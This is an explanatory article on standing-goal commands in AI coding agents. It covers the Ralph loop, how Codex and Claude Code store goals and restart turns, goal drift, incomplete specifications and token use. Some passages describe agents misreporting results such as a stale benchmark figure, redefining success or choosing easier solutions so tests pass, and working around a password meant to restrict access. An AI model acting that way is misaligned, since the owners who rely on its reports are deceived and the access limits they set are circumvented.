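# Standing goal commands in coding agents and drift from what the user meant

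## Standing goals in coding agents and how they part from the user's intent

A standing goal is an objective that the software around an AI coding agent stores for the agent to work towards. The software restarts the agent as often as necessary until the agent meets the goal, or the user clears it or stops the run. Since spring 2026 the main coding agents have had a command for this, usually `/goal` followed by a sentence or a paragraph. The user can then leave the agent running for an hour or overnight. How useful the result is depends on how closely the agent followed the text and how well the text captured what the user wanted.

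### The agent and the software around it

A coding agent is a language model with tools for working on a code base. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a documentation page for the company's agent Codex, the user submits a prompt, then Codex calls the model and carries out the actions in its output, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. Codex repeats this cycle until the task is complete or the user cancels. The model itself only produces text. The *harness* is the program around it that runs the tools, stores the session's state and starts the model's turns. A *turn* is a period of work, often with many tool calls, that ends when the model stops and yields control.

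The *transcript* of a session records the messages, the tool calls and their results. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its *context window*, and a long session exceeds it. The harness then uses *compaction*, replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary. Codex does this automatically and can repeat it, so that work continues over many steps. OpenAI notes that the summary drops details that seem less relevant. Compaction doesn't change the edited files, but the summary may omit a remark the user made two hours earlier.

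In ordinary use, the model stops, the user looks at the result and types the next prompt, and each prompt is a chance to correct the course. A standing goal removes those chances. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) distinguishes the agent loop, in which the model calls tools until it reports that it is done, from a second loop in the harness, which decides whether the work is really finished and, if not, sends the agent back to it. Ronacher, a programmer who has had little success with this method for code meant to last, objects that the "done" signal now goes to another machine instead of a person who had been steering all along. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the same change: auto mode removes the requests for permission before individual tool calls, and `/goal` removes the prompts between turns. With both switched on, the user doesn't have to do anything between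 setting the goal and reading the verdict on whether it was met.

Wording also matters more under a standing goal because, according to OpenAI, the same text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. A careless prompt does little harm when its author is about to check the result and object. gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026) compares an ordinary prompt to a sticky note and a goal to a ticket, which should stay open until somebody has resolved the issue. The security firm Trail of Bits reached a similar view while using goals to hunt for bugs in open-source projects, and its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) recommends writing specific success criteria instead of instructions. In one case the agent had to turn each project's past vulnerabilities into search rules, and every rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not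 the patched one. The rules then flagged 11 possible variants of old bugs across several projects. That criterion leaves an agent very little room for interpretation, though most goals leave more.

### From the Ralph loop to /goal

Programmers had been building the outer loop by hand for about a year. Geoffrey Huntley named the technique Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum of *The Simpsons*, and published it in July 2025, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026). Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes its purest form as one line of shell script that feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent each time the agent exits, in an endless loop. Huntley used it to build a new programming language named CURSED.

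Each pass began with an empty context window. The agent read the specification files and a to-do list, picked the most important item, worked only on that and exited. The window held roughly 170,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and Huntley found that results got worse the more of it a pass used. A new pass had no access to the previous one's reasoning, so Huntley told the agent to write down, next to each test, why the test mattered. The script did not check whether the work was finished. Huntley watched the to-do list "like a hawk", deleted it often, and had the agent write a new one when the old one ran out or the work went off track.

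In December 2025 Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code, which used a hook that ran when the agent tried to stop. Dex, who had been using Ralph since June, was disappointed because the technique's value lay in cutting work into small pieces with independent context windows, and the plugin had kept mainly the part about running forever. The plugin also let the agent end the loop by stating that the task was complete. A critical post, *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, quotes the plugin's instructions, which forbade the agent to output a false "promise" of completion even if it believed the task impossible. The agent therefore had no honest way to end the loop on an impossible task. In Claude Code's current command, the checking model can return a verdict of "impossible" and clear the goal.

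OpenAI built the loop into the harness with version 0.128.0 of Codex CLI, the command-line form of Codex. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reported the release on 30 April 2026 and called the feature OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, which runs until Codex judges the goal complete or exhausts a token budget. The user could create, pause, resume and clear a goal. The feature was experimental until 21 May, when version 0.133.0 enabled it by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.133*). OpenAI's release note of that day, reproduced in *Codex updates* (2026), announced general availability in the Codex app, the code editor extension and the command line. The announcement that gihyo.jp (2026) reprinted described work continuing "across hours or days".

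Anthropic added `/goal` between those two dates, in Claude Code 2.1.139, according to its *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026). Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, also has the command. *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, by Nous Research, credits the design to Codex CLI 0.128.0 and to Eric Traut of OpenAI, but describes the Hermes code as independent.

Unlike Huntley's script, all of these commands send the agent back into the same session. The agent keeps its earlier reasoning, but its transcript grows until the harness has to compact it. The commands differ in which model decides that the work is finished. Codex uses the working model, whereas Claude Code and Hermes Agent use a separate model, the *evaluator*.

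Users no longer have to write the goal themselves. Codex can set its own goal through a tool call, and the engineers at Trail of Bits recommend this method and rarely type the command. Hermes Agent can expand a one-line objective into a fuller contract. Since 10 August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026), Claude Code can propose a completion condition for the user to accept or decline. These features probably make the wording of goals more careful on average, but an agent may also pursue a goal that the user only skimmed.

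### The running example: a faster checkout

OpenAI's guide *Using Goals in Codex*, which the company lists in its *Cookbook* of worked examples, illustrates the command with the checkout of an online shop. Slightly adapted, the goal is this:

> /goal Bring the checkout service's 95th-percentile response time below 120 ms on the checkout benchmark. The correctness tests must keep passing.

A benchmark of this kind sends the service a fixed set of requests and times each one. The 95th percentile, or p95, is the shortest time within which at least 95% of the requests finished. With 1,000 requests, p95 is the 950th-fastest time.

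Engineers prefer the p95 to the average because an average hides a slow minority of requests. Suppose 900 requests take 50 ms each and the other 100 take 900 ms. The average is 135 ms, which looks close to the target, but the p95 is 900 ms because the slowest 10% of requests take that long. However, the p95 puts no limit on the slowest 5%. In the benchmark of 1,000 requests, the condition would hold whether the slowest 50 took 130 ms or ten seconds.

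This is a good goal. A commentary on the guide, *Codex Goals Guide*, identifies the goal's three components: an outcome (p95 below 120 ms), a means of verification (the benchmark) and a constraint (the tests). The method also suits performance work. Even Ronacher, who is uneasy about loops in general, writes that they work "beautifully" for it, since a machine can try a change, measure it, discard it if it fails and keep searching.

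Suppose the shop's owner set this goal because customers were filling their baskets and then giving up on the payment page. The owner wants people who have decided to buy to get through payment quickly, on busy evenings as well as quiet ones, and to be charged the right amount once. The benchmark is a proxy for speed on a busy evening, and the correctness tests are a proxy for charging the right amount. The owner also takes a lot for granted. *Codex Goal Mode Changes the Job From Prompting to Contract Writing* expands the same goal into a page of instructions that list what the agent must leave alone: the payment provider's behaviour, the public interface's response format, the database schema, authentication and the package manager's files. The two-sentence version mentions none of these, and an owner who has never had to think about a database schema would not have known to add it.

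### Intended goal, goal text and working goal

The *intended goal* is what the owner wants, including anything they didn't write down. The *goal text* is the two sentences above. The *working goal* is what the agent's current actions serve. The software has no field for the working goal, so an observer has to infer it from the transcript. This takes some care because useful work often involves detours. An agent that spends forty minutes repairing a broken benchmark script is still working on response time, but it probably isn't if it spends that time renaming variables in the tax module.

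A *specification gap* is a difference between the intended goal and the goal text, and it exists before the agent has done anything. Huntley gives an example from CURSED, where the specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source code into its smallest units, defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes. Huntley noticed after a month, by which time the loop had wasted a lot of work on it, and blamed the operator rather than the tool. The gap can also arise when an agent writes the specification. Dex once wrote half a page about a personal productivity tool, then had one Ralph loop turn it into specifications and another build the software from them, without reading the specifications or the code. The software was poor, and when Dex later read the specifications, they were "way off base".

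*Goal drift* happens later, as the working goal moves away from the goal text during a run. The best-known anecdote is about what Huntley called overbaking, the strange results of leaving a Ralph loop running too long. Dex remembers that one result was support for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The anecdote is rather weak evidence of drift. Dex is retelling a meetup talk, and Huntley's published prompts told the agent to choose the most important thing to do next. That instruction excludes almost nothing, so it is hard to tell whether the agent had departed from the goal text or was still following it. Drift is easier to recognise with a narrow goal like the checkout one. If the agent starts on the slow database queries behind the payment page and, ten turns later, is rewriting error handling across the whole shop, it has departed from the goal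 text, even if the new error handling is good. Recent models rarely forget such a definite goal outright. Not every departure is a loss to the user, and Huntley found some of the unspecified behaviour that Ralph produced "quite nice".

The owner's intention may also change while the text stays the same. If the owner signs with a new payment provider halfway through the run, making the old provider's code faster is no longer worth anything, even though the text was accurate when the owner wrote it and the agent has not drifted. OpenAI tells users they can edit the goal itself or send messages during a run to adjust its constraints. Hermes Agent has a `/subgoal` command for adding criteria to a goal in progress. Nous Research gives the example of a user who asks for failing tests to pass and then realises that a new test for the bug would also be useful. These features help only users who are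 following the run, and much of the appeal of a standing goal is not having to follow it.

Finally, the agent's report may not match its work. For example, the closing message may give a p95 of 112 ms that was measured before the last three edits, or on only a quarter of the requests. Even if the goal text has no flaws and every action served it, the owner has a false belief about the result. In an ordinary session, the owner might catch this when reading the code. Under a standing goal, the report can end the run because, according to Anthropic, the evaluator in Claude Code judges from the conversation and does not run commands or read files itself. Nous Research also warns that its own judge will sometimes declare a goal done while work remains.

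A *false completion* is a run that ends as "met" when the intended goal, or even the goal text, is not satisfied. A misleading report can cause one, for example by relying on a stale measurement, which rerunning the benchmark would expose in a minute. A specification gap can also cause one, even if every sentence of the report is true. The p95 may really be 112 ms and the tests may really pass, while customers still give up on the payment page because the slow requests are among the 5% that the target ignores. Rerunning the benchmark would only confirm the 112 ms, so the owner would have to look at the shop itself to find the problem.

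## How the goal is stored and the agent restarted

When the shop's owner sets the checkout goal in Codex, Codex sends the text to the model and saves it in a small database on the owner's computer. After each turn, Codex checks the goal's status in the database and starts another turn if the goal is still active, so the model doesn't have to keep a record of unfinished work. Codex's source code is public, and several programmers traced this mechanism through it between April and June 2026. Their accounts conflict in places, mostly because they read different versions. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.170.0 for 18 November, so some details have probably changed again since.

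### The goal record in Codex

Codex calls a session a thread, and each thread can have one goal at a time. 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析* lists the main fields of the goal's record: the goal text (up to 4,000 characters), a status, an optional token budget, the tokens and seconds used so far, and when the goal was created and last changed. Every goal also has its own identifier. If the owner replaces the goal while a tool is still running, the usage figures for that tool call carry the old identifier, so Codex ignores them instead of counting them toward the new goal.

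The record has no list of subtasks. According to a code walkthrough on CSDN, a Chinese platform for software developers, the agent works out again each turn what the goal still requires. A bad early plan therefore doesn't become a permanent part of the goal. The disadvantage is that Codex keeps no lasting record of which requirements the agent has already met.

A goal has one of six statuses, and Codex continues it only while it is *active*. The user can set it to *paused*, and the agent can mark it *complete*, or *blocked* if the agent can't go on without help. Codex itself sets *budget_limited* when the goal has used up its tokens and *usage_limited* when the run hits an account or service limit. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) lists only four statuses, without *blocked* and *usage_limited*, because it describes the original code of April 2026. CSDN and 60ke found all six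 in later code.

The model has three tools for working with the goal record. With `get_goal` it reads the goal, its status and the remaining budget. With `create_goal` it can set a goal, but OpenAI instructs it to do so only on an explicit request, and the call fails if the thread already has a goal. With `update_goal` it can only change the status to *complete* or *blocked*. None of the tools lets it pause or resume the goal, raise the budget or change the text, for example to relax the target from 120 ms to 150 ms if 120 ms turns out to be hard to reach.

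In the April version, *complete* was the only status the agent could set. An agent facing an impossible goal was in much the same position as under the Ralph plugin of the previous December, although the user could still pause the run. The later *blocked* status let the agent stop without falsely marking the goal complete.

### When Codex starts another turn

Suppose the agent speeds up one database query, measures a p95 of 150 ms, reports the result and says it will look at the payment page next. In an ordinary session it would then wait for the owner. With an active goal, Codex adds the turn's tokens and time to the record, then checks whether it may continue.

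Codex restarts the agent automatically only when no other turn is running and no message from the user is waiting. The session must also be one that Codex saves, and it must not be in Plan mode, in which the agent proposes work without carrying it out. If the goal is active, Codex prepares the next turn, then reads the database again in case the user has paused or replaced the goal. In *Codex Source Dive (II)*, luna-shi regards these checks as part of the user's control over the agent, since a message from the user always takes precedence over an automatic restart.

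Codex then inserts the *continuation prompt*, the message that restarts the agent's work on the unfinished goal. The user doesn't see it, but the model receives it in the same role as a user's message. The new turn uses the session's current model, tools and permissions, so if the owner tightened the permissions during the last turn, the new settings apply.

The accounts disagree about how often this happens. patleeman writes that Codex continues only once after each explicit trigger, such as the reopening of a session. According to CSDN, a new check runs at the end of every turn. CSDN's version fits what users have observed. For example, the software firm Relux Works logged 173 restarts in a single session in September.

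It is less clear what Codex does when the agent has stopped working but the goal is still active. According to patleeman, if an automatically started turn contains no tool calls, Codex does not restart the agent until the user, a tool or some outside change reactivates the loop. Without this safeguard, an agent that only writes "I will continue with the payment page" would receive the same prompt repeatedly. In the later code, CSDN found the rule in a programmer's comment but no separate field to implement it, whereas 60ke believes Codex enforces it by tracking which turn it started automatically. OpenAI evidently intended the safeguard, but it may not have worked in every version.

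In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, a user reports that the agent asked for a minor authorisation that was not part of the goal or the plan, then kept sending four or five messages a minute from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. That would be about 1,500 messages. The safeguard should have stopped this if the turns contained no tool calls, but the user doesn't say whether they contained any. `/goal` was still experimental at the time.

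Reopening a session can also restart the work. In the April code, reopening reactivated even a paused goal, so an owner who paused the checkout goal in the evening would have restarted it by opening the session the next morning. In the later code described on CSDN, a goal continues only if it was still active.

### The continuation prompt

Willison observed on the day of the release that OpenAI had implemented the feature mainly through two prompts, one for continuing and one for an exhausted budget. The continuation prompt has grown into a page of text, which CSDN reproduces. Apart from the goal text and the budget figures, it is the same for every goal. OpenAI gives no reasons for the individual instructions, but most of them are easy to read as a list of things that an agent might do wrong. In the order of the prompt, with the checkout goal as the example, the expected failures are roughly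 these:

- The agent gives the goal text too much authority. OpenAI marks the text as data from the user that describes a task and does not rank above the agent's other instructions. The owner might have pasted a customer's complaint into the goal, and a sentence in that complaint shouldn't be able to cancel a safety rule.
- It shrinks the goal to fit the turn. An agent that has time for only one query might decide that the goal was to speed up that query. OpenAI tells it to leave the whole goal in place, make concrete progress and accept some rough edges for now.
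- It relies on memory, for example on an old p95. OpenAI tells it to inspect the current files and results before it uses anything from the earlier conversation.
- It plans instead of working. The agent may keep a visible plan for longer work, but an updated plan doesn't count as progress.
- It picks an easier problem. OpenAI forbids a narrower or safer solution that the agent prefers only because the current tests are more likely to pass.
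- It redefines success around the work it has finished. At 131 ms, "a large improvement in response time" is a tempting description of the goal. The agent must keep the original scope and, before it declares the goal complete, carry out a *completion audit*, a check of each requirement against evidence.
- It gives up early, either by calling the goal blocked at the first obstacle or by calling it complete because the budget is running out.

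Nearly all of these are forms of goal drift, or of stopping before the goal text is satisfied. Codex has no code that compares the agent's edits with the goal, so the prompt works only as far as the model follows it. CSDN calls the prompt the most important text for the agent's behaviour in this mode, and 60ke admires its design, but neither compared runs with and without it. Repeating the full goal at every restart, whatever has happened to the rest of the conversation, probably does help.

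The prompt can do much less about a specification gap, and one instruction might make it harder to close. OpenAI counts an edit as aligned "only if it makes the requested final state more true". An agent that began to speed up slow requests that don't affect the p95 could conclude that it had left its task. It could also read the instruction more broadly, because the completion audit includes requirements from any plans, specifications and user instructions that the goal refers to. That helps if the owner has written the wish down in one of them.

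### Blocked goals and exhausted budgets

The agent may mark a goal as blocked only if the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns, counting the first, and it can't make meaningful progress without the user or a change in outside circumstances. If the user resumes a blocked goal, the count starts again. OpenAI also requires the agent to mark the goal as blocked after three such turns, rather than keep reporting that it is stuck while the goal stays active.

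For example, if the checkout benchmark needs a password that the agent doesn't have, the agent can't stop after the first failed login. It has to look for another way to measure response times, or work on something that doesn't need the benchmark. This is sensible because many obstacles disappear on the second attempt. It is riskier if the password is meant to restrict access, since the agent then has two more turns to find a way around it. OpenAI doesn't grant extra permissions for those turns, but the prompt pushes the agent to continue.

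The three-turn rule exists only as an instruction. CSDN found that the software accepts *blocked* whenever the model sends it and doesn't count how often an obstacle has occurred. 60ke's small simulation of the goal system rejects the first two attempts to send *blocked*, which could suggest that Codex does too. Three turns may also pass quickly. Relux Works recorded 173 restarts in 48 minutes, or about 17 seconds each. At that pace, a test server that was down for one minute could satisfy the rule.

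The rule does not let the agent call a goal blocked on the grounds that the work is hard, slow or uncertain, or that it "would benefit from clarification". If the owner's two-sentence goal doesn't say whether the agent may change the database schema, the agent is supposed to keep going, and the owner may learn what it decided only from the result.

A token budget gives the owner a firmer limit. Codex updates the count after each tool call, and when the total reaches the budget, it sets the status to *budget_limited* and starts no more turns. The current turn continues, but Codex inserts a message telling the agent to begin no substantial new work, summarise its progress and what remains, and leave the user with a clear next step. The final total can therefore be somewhat higher than the budget.

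When the tokens run out, the agent may still declare the goal complete, but only if it has met the target. In luna-shi's checkout example, if p95 has fallen from 180 ms to 130 ms by then, the goal is marked budget-limited, not complete. A user can therefore tell from the status alone that the target is still unmet.

### Claude Code's version

In Claude Code, the user writes a completion condition, also of up to 4,000 characters. The condition also serves as the first instruction, so the agent starts immediately without a separate prompt. When the turn ends, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to the evaluator, which is a small, fast model by default. If the evaluator judges the condition unmet, Claude Code starts another turn and gives the agent the evaluator's reason as guidance.

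The evaluator's reason might be that the latest benchmark shows a p95 of 131 ms, or that the agent hasn't run the correctness tests since its last edit. This is more specific than Codex's fixed prompt and can point the agent to what is missing. It also gives a second model some influence over what the agent does next, so if the evaluator misreads the condition, the agent may spend its next turn acting on that mistake. The user can see each verdict in the transcript and open the reason behind it.

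A goal doesn't change the agent's permissions. In Manual mode, Claude Code still asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow, so an overnight run could stop at the first test command and wait until morning for approval. Anthropic recommends auto mode for unattended goals. Claude Code's goal command has no separate token budget. The user can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, and the agent reports its progress against it, but the evaluator has to judge from the conversation whether the limit has been reached, whereas Codex counts tokens itself.

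Claude Code stops the loop if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. It prints a warning and returns control to the user, but keeps the goal set and resumes checking after the user's next message. This safeguard would probably have prevented most of that night's messages to the user on OpenAI's forum, if the agent there was only repeating its request.

If a turn fails because of an error that the user has to fix, Claude Code clears the goal, and the user has to set it again. These errors are a failed login that Claude Code can't repair, an exhausted credit balance, a context overflow that compaction couldn't resolve, and the loss of access to the model. After an overloaded server or a dropped connection, recent versions retry automatically up to three times and then pause the goal. If retrying would only repeat the failure, as with a usage limit,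 the goal pauses immediately, and in some sessions the work resumes automatically when the limit resets.

When the user reopens a session, Claude Code restores a goal that was still active but resets its turn count, timer and token count. The status then shows only the turns, time and tokens used since reopening. Codex keeps the running total in its database.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
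| Reason for another turn | The goal's status is still active | The evaluator judges the condition unmet |
| Message to the agent | A fixed prompt with the goal text and budget figures | The evaluator's reason |
| Limit on the run | An optional token budget, which Codex counts | A clause in the condition, which the evaluator judges |
| Impossible goal | The agent can mark it blocked after three turns | The evaluator can judge it impossible |
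| Turns without tool calls | Codex is meant to skip the next restart | Claude Code stops the loop after several in a row |
| Reopened session | An active goal continues with its old totals | An active goal continues with new totals |

### Polling while the agent waits

Both designs assume that the agent has something useful to do in the next turn. Often it can do nothing useful until a long test run or another agent finishes. None of Codex's six statuses means "waiting", so the goal stays active and Codex restarts the agent, which can only check the unfinished job again.

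Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes an extreme case from September 2026, with Codex 0.154. An agent that coordinated several others was mostly waiting for them to finish. Codex restarted it 0.03 seconds after the end of each turn, 173 times in 48 minutes, until the model's provider refused further requests. Each time, the model reread the whole conversation, which was between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens long, for a total of at least 20 million tokens.

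Relux Works blames a combination of features. By that version, the agent could count waiting as legitimate only if it had checked on a running process, so it kept checking. Codex had a tool that let an agent sleep for a while, but by default it was available only to GPT-6 Astra, and this agent ran on a different model.

The firm also searched its archive of 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September. Only 52 used a goal, but they accounted for half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. Sessions with a goal averaged about 570 million tokens, and those without averaged about 8 million. Waiting can't explain the whole difference, because people set goals for their longest jobs, which would have used more tokens anyway. The figures also come from one firm's unpublished logs, and that firm runs more agents in parallel than the owner of a small shop would. The 48-minute log is stronger evidence about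 waiting, because waiting was the agent's main task there.

The cost is lower than the token counts suggest. Providers store the processed conversation in a cache and charge less for the parts they can reuse. In Relux Works' archive, 97.8% of the input came from the cache, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. Relux Works still used up the weekly limit of a $200 subscription fifteen times over the summer, typically within a day.

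Relux Works advises users to put a budget on every goal, but a budget may be slow to stop this kind of loop. According to CSDN's reading of the code, Codex counts only output and uncached input against the budget. With a conversation of 240,000 tokens and the archive's average cache rate, one check would use about 5,000 tokens of the budget. A budget of 200,000 tokens would allow nearly forty checks, in which the model would read about nine million tokens. To address the cause, Relux Works also suggests turning on the sleep tool for every model and having the agent wait for all its child processes in a single call, though it hadn't yet tested these changes at scale.

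Claude Code avoids most of the problem by not running the evaluator while a background command or another agent is running. When the work finishes, the result arrives as a new turn. After the goal has waited for 30 minutes, Claude Code prompts the agent to check for stuck processes, then prompts it again after another hour and every two hours after that. In an idle session, it does this at most three times before waiting for the user. In Hermes Agent, the user decides whether to wait and can type `/goal wait` with a process's number to hold the loop until that process ends.

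## What the written goal leaves out

All of these mechanisms work towards the goal text, which in the checkout example is two sentences long. Suppose the agent finds that a fraud check adds 60 ms to every request. If the shop confirmed orders first and checked for fraud afterwards, the p95 would fall from 150 ms to 90 ms, and the correctness tests might well still pass. But the shop would then have to cancel some orders it had already confirmed. The owner has never considered whether that is acceptable, and neither sentence of the goal settles it.

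### The goal as an incomplete contract

Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same difficulty in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what follows from every action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such contracts are routinely impossible to write, and that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. Their paper is about reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour, but most of the reasons apply equally to a goal written in English.

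Written goals leave things out partly because nobody can foresee every circumstance, such as the fraud check. Thinking and drafting also take effort, so the owner may know that the code should stay readable but not spend an evening defining "readable". Some wishes are too hard to verify. The agent can't find out overnight whether customers have stopped giving up on the payment page, so the owner specifies a response time instead. Finally, people sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, more careful writing will narrow the specification gap but won't close it.

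Contracts between people mostly work despite their gaps because law, custom and reputation supply *implied terms*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the carrier walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot whose reward counts only boxes would ignore the vase.

A current coding agent is much more like the human carrier than that robot. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so hardly any owner needs to tell it not to delete old orders to speed up the database. But general custom can't settle every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the right way to treat the vase changes if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, or if the vase is sacred to those patients. Likewise, whether to postpone a fraud check depends on how much this particular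 shop loses to fraud.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often meet requirements that the prompt omits, but inconsistently, and that this behaviour is more likely to get worse after a model update. The study collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of each prompt and checked the outputs automatically. Putting every requirement into a single prompt lowered performance. The drop is probably smaller now, because newer models cope better with long instructions.

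### Deciding what to want before seeing a result

Researchers in human-computer interaction doubt that owners know what they want, even in the circumstances they have thought about. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) describes the gap between a person's initial idea and a prompt that would produce a good result. People don't know how to frame the task so the model can do it, how best to instruct the model, or what output to expect.

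People form their intentions partly by working, but older accounts of interaction mostly took the user's intention as given and studied how an interface could help carry it out. In an example from Subramonyam and colleagues, a writer imagines a long section heading, realises that it would look cumbersome and settles on a shorter one. Similarly, in an ordinary session, the shop's owner realises that they care about the total only after seeing a payment page that appears quickly but shows the total half a second late. With a standing goal, the owner has to know exactly what they want at the start. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists this gulf among the core challenges, so better models haven't removed it.

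In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write a specification for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. For the colleague, they described the purpose and left the method open. For the AI, they wrote rigid step-by-step instructions with compulsory check-ins, because they expected it to take the text literally and, as one participant put it, "just steamroll right ahead". They also had to anticipate ambiguities that people normally notice only when they see the output. But the participants didn't run their specifications, so the study is evidence about what people believe AI needs, and the long lists of steps may not have worked any better than open-ended specifications.

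### What the makers' advice repairs

The checkout goal leaves out constraints the owner could have stated, such as not renting more servers, and tacit standards, such as keeping the faster code understandable to the next programmer. It also leaves out trade-offs the owner hasn't faced yet. Besides skipping the fraud check, the agent might cache prices, which is faster but shows some customers yesterday's price. The goal also doesn't specify how many customers the benchmark should simulate at once.

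Anthropic recommends a condition with one measurable end state, a stated check and any constraints that matter, plus a limit on turns or time if the user wants one. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* gives similar advice and adds that the user should point Codex to the files it must read first. Applied to the checkout, each part repairs something different:

| Advice | Example for the checkout | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
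|---|---|---|---|
| One measurable end state | p95 below 120 ms | Doubt about when to stop | Whether customers notice the difference |
| A stated check | Run the benchmark with 200 simultaneous customers after the last edit and show the output | Old or partial measurements | Anything the benchmark doesn't measure |
| Constraints | Don't change the database schema | Limits the owner knows about | Limits the owner hasn't thought of, and standards that are hard to put as a rule |
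| A stopping rule | Stop after 20 turns | Open-ended spending | The state of the work at that point |
| Files to read first | Read the notes on the payment system | Knowledge that somebody wrote down | Knowledge that nobody wrote down |

None of these parts settles a trade-off that the owner hasn't noticed. OpenAI comes closest with an example goal in which Codex improves a set of prompts until they reach a target score, or until further changes "would need product or policy guidance". The shop owner could similarly write "stop if the next improvement would change what customers see or when we check for fraud". This makes stopping part of the objective, which matters because Codex's continuation prompt otherwise includes an instruction not to stop merely because clarification would help. The stopping condition still works only if the agent recognises the trade-off.

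A sharper target can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. A coding agent's edits can also trade one quality for another, though the agent doesn't work for wages. If there are easy savings in the checkout code, the agent can reach 120 ms without hurting anything else. To reach 40 ms, it would probably have to sacrifice something, most likely something the benchmark and tests don't measure.

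### What Trail of Bits learned about wording

Trail of Bits tried both overly narrow and overly vague goals in the first weeks of Patch the Planet, its bug-hunting project with OpenAI. For one narrow goal, the engineers gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked it to find related mistakes elsewhere in the code. Codex found none. When they replaced the root cause with one sentence describing the class of bug, it found many. The engineers reported nine, and the projects' maintainers had fixed three of them by the time the firm published its account in July 2026.

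By contrast, the firm calls "find bugs in [X]" one of the worst goals of the project. The agent couldn't determine when it had finished, so it kept running and found bugs with no practical importance.

The failure of the exact root cause is consistent with the advice to be specific, because a measurable end state restricts which results count, whereas the root cause restricted where and how the agent looked. This fits the firm's preference for success criteria over instructions. If the engineers want the agent to use fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to make it fail, they write only "use fuzzing", because "build a new fuzzing harness" would rule out an existing one that might be just as good.

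Describing the outcome alone can take a page. One goal for the software library kubernetes-client required exactly one unreported critical vulnerability that a remote attacker could exploit in a normal configuration. The agent had to reject any finding that assumed the attacker already had credentials or control of the local settings, search for duplicates, and produce a safe proof. Much of this is what a security researcher would understand by "a real bug". The engineers keep such definitions in a threat-model file, so the agent can read a standard that would otherwise be tacit. They used the file with almost every goal.

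They also write persistence into their goals and treat "no bugs found" as an intermediate result. That makes sense for large codebases that almost certainly contain more bugs, but in a small, well-checked one it could leave the agent with an impossible goal.

When Codex was searching for bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library, it kept fuzzing the parts of the code it had found first, so the engineers added a requirement for coverage, meaning how much of the code the search reached. Codex then pursued coverage at the expense of bug-hunting, which became lacklustre. Taking coverage out of the goal worked "drastically better". The engineers had Codex survey the whole code base and choose the five most promising areas to attack, then ran a separate session for each, plus one with no assigned area.

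This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's problem, although here the agent could measure both outcomes. A goal can still have more than one requirement. "The correctness tests must keep passing" is a pass-or-fail condition, so it competes less with speed than "and improve the payment code as much as possible" would.

After Codex drafts a goal, Trail of Bits asks it to look for ways a future model could satisfy the text lazily, and to close them before the run. The engineers had noticed, for instance, that Codex tended not to read a whole code base even when they asked it to. This kind of review can catch loopholes that are visible in the text, but the agent drafting the goal knows no more than the agent carrying it out about how the shop's owner feels about cancelled orders, so the review can't supply that information.

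These results come from field experience without a control group. They show that goals of this kind can lead agents to real bugs, since maintainers accepted and fixed some of them, including a miscompilation in the Rust compiler. They are much weaker evidence that the wording made the difference, because the firm doesn't report how many runs each wording had or whether the budgets were the same, and results vary between runs of the same goal. The engineers also rewrote goals after seeing them fail, so the later versions benefited from what they had learned about the code. In the Rust work, two separate checks and a human reviewer filtered the candidates, which probably improved the reports as much as the goal did.

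The firm writes that its engineers arrived at the same techniques independently, but they also shared tips, and as a partner of OpenAI it has some interest in reporting success. Bug-hunting is also an unusual task because there are many right answers and a proof can confirm each one. Still, the difference between zero and nine reported bugs is large, and trying a shorter description takes very little effort.

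### Whether agents notice a gap and ask

Controlled experiments have mostly addressed a narrower question: whether an agent notices that its instructions are incomplete and whether asking helps. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 issues from open-source Python projects and had a model shorten them, removing details such as error messages. Six models worked from the full issue, the shortened one, or the shortened one with a simulated user who knew the full text. When the instructions required them to ask questions, all six did better than with the shortened issue alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of its performance on the full issues.

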